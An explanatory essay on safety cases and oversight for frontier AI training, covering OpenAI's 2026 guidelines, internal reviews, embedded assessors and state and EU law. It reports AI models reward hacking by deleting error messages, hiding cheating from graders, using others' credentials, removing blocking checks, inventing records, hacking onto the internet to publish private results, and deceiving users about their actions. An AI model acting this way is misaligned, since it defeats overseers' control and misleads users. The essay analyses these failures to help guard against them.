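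Developers of weaker models can make the simpler argument that their models aren't able to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case for releasing a model, with a limit of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody could establish this by watching the model in use, since that would take 30 million years without such an event. Instead, the developer lists the abilities a model would need to cause such an event and uses tests to show that it lacks them. The argument fails once a model has those abilities, and Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such models.

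### What older industries would add

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, University of York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following much of the method. Their main criticism is about timing. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence for its safety. AI developers tend to build the model first, then test it and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. The researchers want developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. It might record why a developer chose an architecture that made the model more capable but its reasoning harder to read.

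Older industries also keep a hazard log, a running list of known dangers and what the company is doing about each. Somebody has to be responsible for deciding whether to accept the residual risk or spend more to reduce it. In the invented case above, nobody has accepted the remaining one-in-17,000 chance, and there is no record of what went wrong in the previous run.

British safety regulation expects companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues think this principle could help with AI, where the possible harm is so large that an ordinary risk assessment gives an infinite answer. It may help less than they hope. Halving a one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction saves an expected

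0.00005 × 8 × 10⁹ = 400,000 lives.

Even if a life is valued at only $1 million, a precaution expected to save 400,000 lives would be worth $400 billion, so a developer could hardly ever claim to have done enough.

Without a real process behind it, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that staff write to confirm a decision already made. This critique is a little unfair to the 2024 paper, which does mention that developers may write a case before building a system and keep updating it. Buhl and colleagues also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in older industries, although most practitioners consider them effective.

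### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published its initial guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

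The first line of defence in the guidelines is alignment, which starts with the training tasks. Suppose a task asks a model to repair a program, and the automatic test checks only that the program stops reporting errors. A model that deletes the error messages will pass. OpenAI wants AI agents and people to find and fix such tasks, and to analyse earlier runs. A bad task can do a lot of damage because a model that learns to cheat may also become misaligned in other ways, as Anthropic's researchers found.

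Reviewers will miss some bad tasks, so OpenAI also wants graders to penalise models that exploit them. Suppose that passing a task earns 1 point and failing earns 0. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and a trick always passes unless the grader spots it. If a spotted trick earns 0, cheating pays unless the grader catches more than 70% of tricks. If a spotted trick loses a point, the grader needs to catch only a little over 35%, because at that rate cheating earns

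0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × (−1) = 0.3,

the same as honest work. On a harder task, where honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the two figures rise to 95% and 47.5%. The graders therefore need to be most reliable on the hardest tasks, where a trick is probably also hardest to recognise.

The guidelines prohibit showing automated graders the model's written reasoning, even though it is often the clearest evidence of cheating. Shah and colleagues warned that penalising this reasoning could teach the model to hide its cheating. When the reasoning has no effect on the score, the model has less incentive to disguise it, and it remains useful to people and monitoring systems. However, the graders will miss more cheating, so the model will be rewarded for it more often.

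The guidelines also ask developers to contain models during training and to monitor what they do.

Developers would also have to measure alignment and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so tests like these can help a developer choose the safer of two models. They are less useful for a safety case, which has to estimate how often a particular model will misbehave.

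OpenAI looks for rare failures with AI auditors that repeatedly change a task to provoke bad behaviour. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make these audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. An audit that found nothing would be more convincing if OpenAI also planted known faults and reported how many the auditors missed.

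The guidelines name three people who would approve a run: the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Staff would also write down their objections and imagine in advance how the run could fail. Mowshowitz thinks the list would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, though not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff, so one level of management wouldn't hold them all. He wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would matter for the invented case above, because its least supported number was the chance that a model tries to break out.

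Mowshowitz also quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI starts by assuming that reinforcement learning must go ahead and that the company will try to minimise incidents. Heelan objects to this, and thinks a company should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems. His demand is closer to how safety cases work elsewhere, since a developer that can't make the case can't proceed.

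### Reviews between research, internal use and release

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that AI developers promised to halt development and deployment if their safeguards were insufficient, and to test models during training and before and after deployment. But the rules were often stricter for more dangerous models. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before deployment, but only "Critical" models also needed them during development. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical.

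OpenAI has since described a more regular system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The system divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when staff know least about the model's alignment, OpenAI relies mainly on restricting and monitoring the model. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages during internal deployment. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's good behaviour.

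OpenAI writes that an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording does not specify which decisions go to either body.

A model can also pass review because nobody has thought of the right test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company had begun to use internally on a limited scale. Employees saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model was told to keep its benchmark results private, but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

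The staged system worked in one respect, because OpenAI discovered the fault with a few users instead of millions. But OpenAI wrongly treated internal use as a trial that posed no risk to outsiders. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was like an aeroplane falling out of the sky on a test flight and landing on people who weren't even passengers. The review before internal use therefore needs to be almost as strict as the one before release, at least for models that can reach the internet.

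### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at staying within its authority. It didn't always tell users honestly which actions it had taken. It would also push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

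According to the *Journal*, researchers raised these concerns during internal testing and OpenAI scrapped the release. The newspaper attributes the decision to the company as a whole, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff could have blocked the model if senior managers had wanted to sell it.

OpenAI gave up a release and at least some of its reinforcement learning, at a time when Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear lead with its most capable models. Outsiders can't measure the loss, but OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model, which would avoid repeating the pretraining. By December it had published safety documents for GPT-6.2. The cancellation probably left OpenAI with a weaker product than planned for a few months, a much smaller loss than abandoning a whole generation of models would have been.

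The case shows that a developer's own review can stop a release. It was a fairly easy test, though, because OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back. Altman said on CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

A harder test would be a model that customers loved but whose safety was unclear. GPT-6 Astra came closer to this, because OpenAI released it even though outside testers couldn't vouch for its safety. GPT-6.1 Astra also stood out because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, the model before it. If the two had been equally deceptive, comparing them would have shown no problem.

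### What embedded evaluators received

Outside assessors could check a company's reviews of itself. Amodei and Altman both promised in September 2026 to give such assessors nearly as much access as an employee has. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, with Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI systems, and with Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models. Mowshowitz collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

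| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a broader study of the monitors still awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
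| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The four will see much more than outsiders usually do. Depending on the task, OpenAI gives them unreleased models, saved versions from different points in training, source code, training data and monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within its one run, and it might well find failures that OpenAI's monitors missed.

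Critics compare this with what Altman promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reproduced by Head Topics, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report that a manager had ignored a warning.

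OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but they don't show that it fulfils the promise.

The evaluators' tasks may matter more than their access. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedding evaluators. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents. An evaluator limited to one agreed run won't find out if another run was more dangerous.

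Apollo's publishing terms are a compromise. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, as they did with METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research.

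Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise and say its structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately while working with outside safety researchers. They may resent the company, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised far more. The firings could also discourage other employees from speaking openly to the assessors.

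### What the law reaches

Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways, a regulator often has to approve a safety case before a company may build or operate a facility. California, New York and the European Union give no one that power of approval over a frontier training run.

American states have acted ahead of Congress, including California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also assess the risk of catastrophe from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers don't need permission to train a model, and the law doesn't require an independent audit.

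OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers internal models only "in some cases", when they might get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The company can change those practices whenever it likes, just as Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

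New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

The EU's AI Act applies earlier in development, though only for some models. Its duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that stays entirely inside the company can fall outside them. For models that will reach the market, the accompanying code of practice asks developers to assess and reduce serious risks throughout development and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators before release. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

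| Rule | Training and internal use | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk assessments for internal use; no approval of training | The developer, which reports to the state; the attorney general enforces | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | The developer, which reports to a new state office; the attorney general enforces | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
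| EU AI Act and code | Risk management during development for models bound for the market | The developer and outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office enforces | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the EU can restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House accord | Safety controls inside the company | Independent assessors | No legal penalty |

For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the highest European fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times the Californian maximum of $1 million for a single violation. Such a company takes in more than $1 million every 15 minutes, so the Californian fine is unlikely to make it delay a training run, though the bad publicity might.

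Courts could impose much more than these fines. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved OpenAI's guardrails. Mowshowitz isn't sure that the Florida case has merit, and some commentators expect it to fail on free-speech grounds. If either state won a strong enough order, a judge could control development in a way that no legislature has yet authorised.

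The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to internal controls and outside checks. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so the accord has had at least one visible effect. The accord may also explain why the assessments are narrower than Altman's promise. According to ITPro, OpenAI describes the commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", which a company can satisfy without giving anyone the same access as an employee.

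None of these rules specifies how much evidence is enough to start a training run. Carmakers can follow an international standard that sets the level of safety each component needs, but Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI has nothing comparable. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI called in September for international standards to define high-quality evidence and set minimum levels of rigour for safeguards.

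Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could decide, for example, how many escape attempts a containment system must withstand, or how often monitors may miss a planted attack. An assessor could then reject a safety case for not meeting a standard, whereas today an assessor can only report disagreeing with the developer. The three founders might write standards that they already meet, and they can't bind companies that don't join. A company whose safety case failed could still start the training run unless governments adopt the standards or members agree to penalties.
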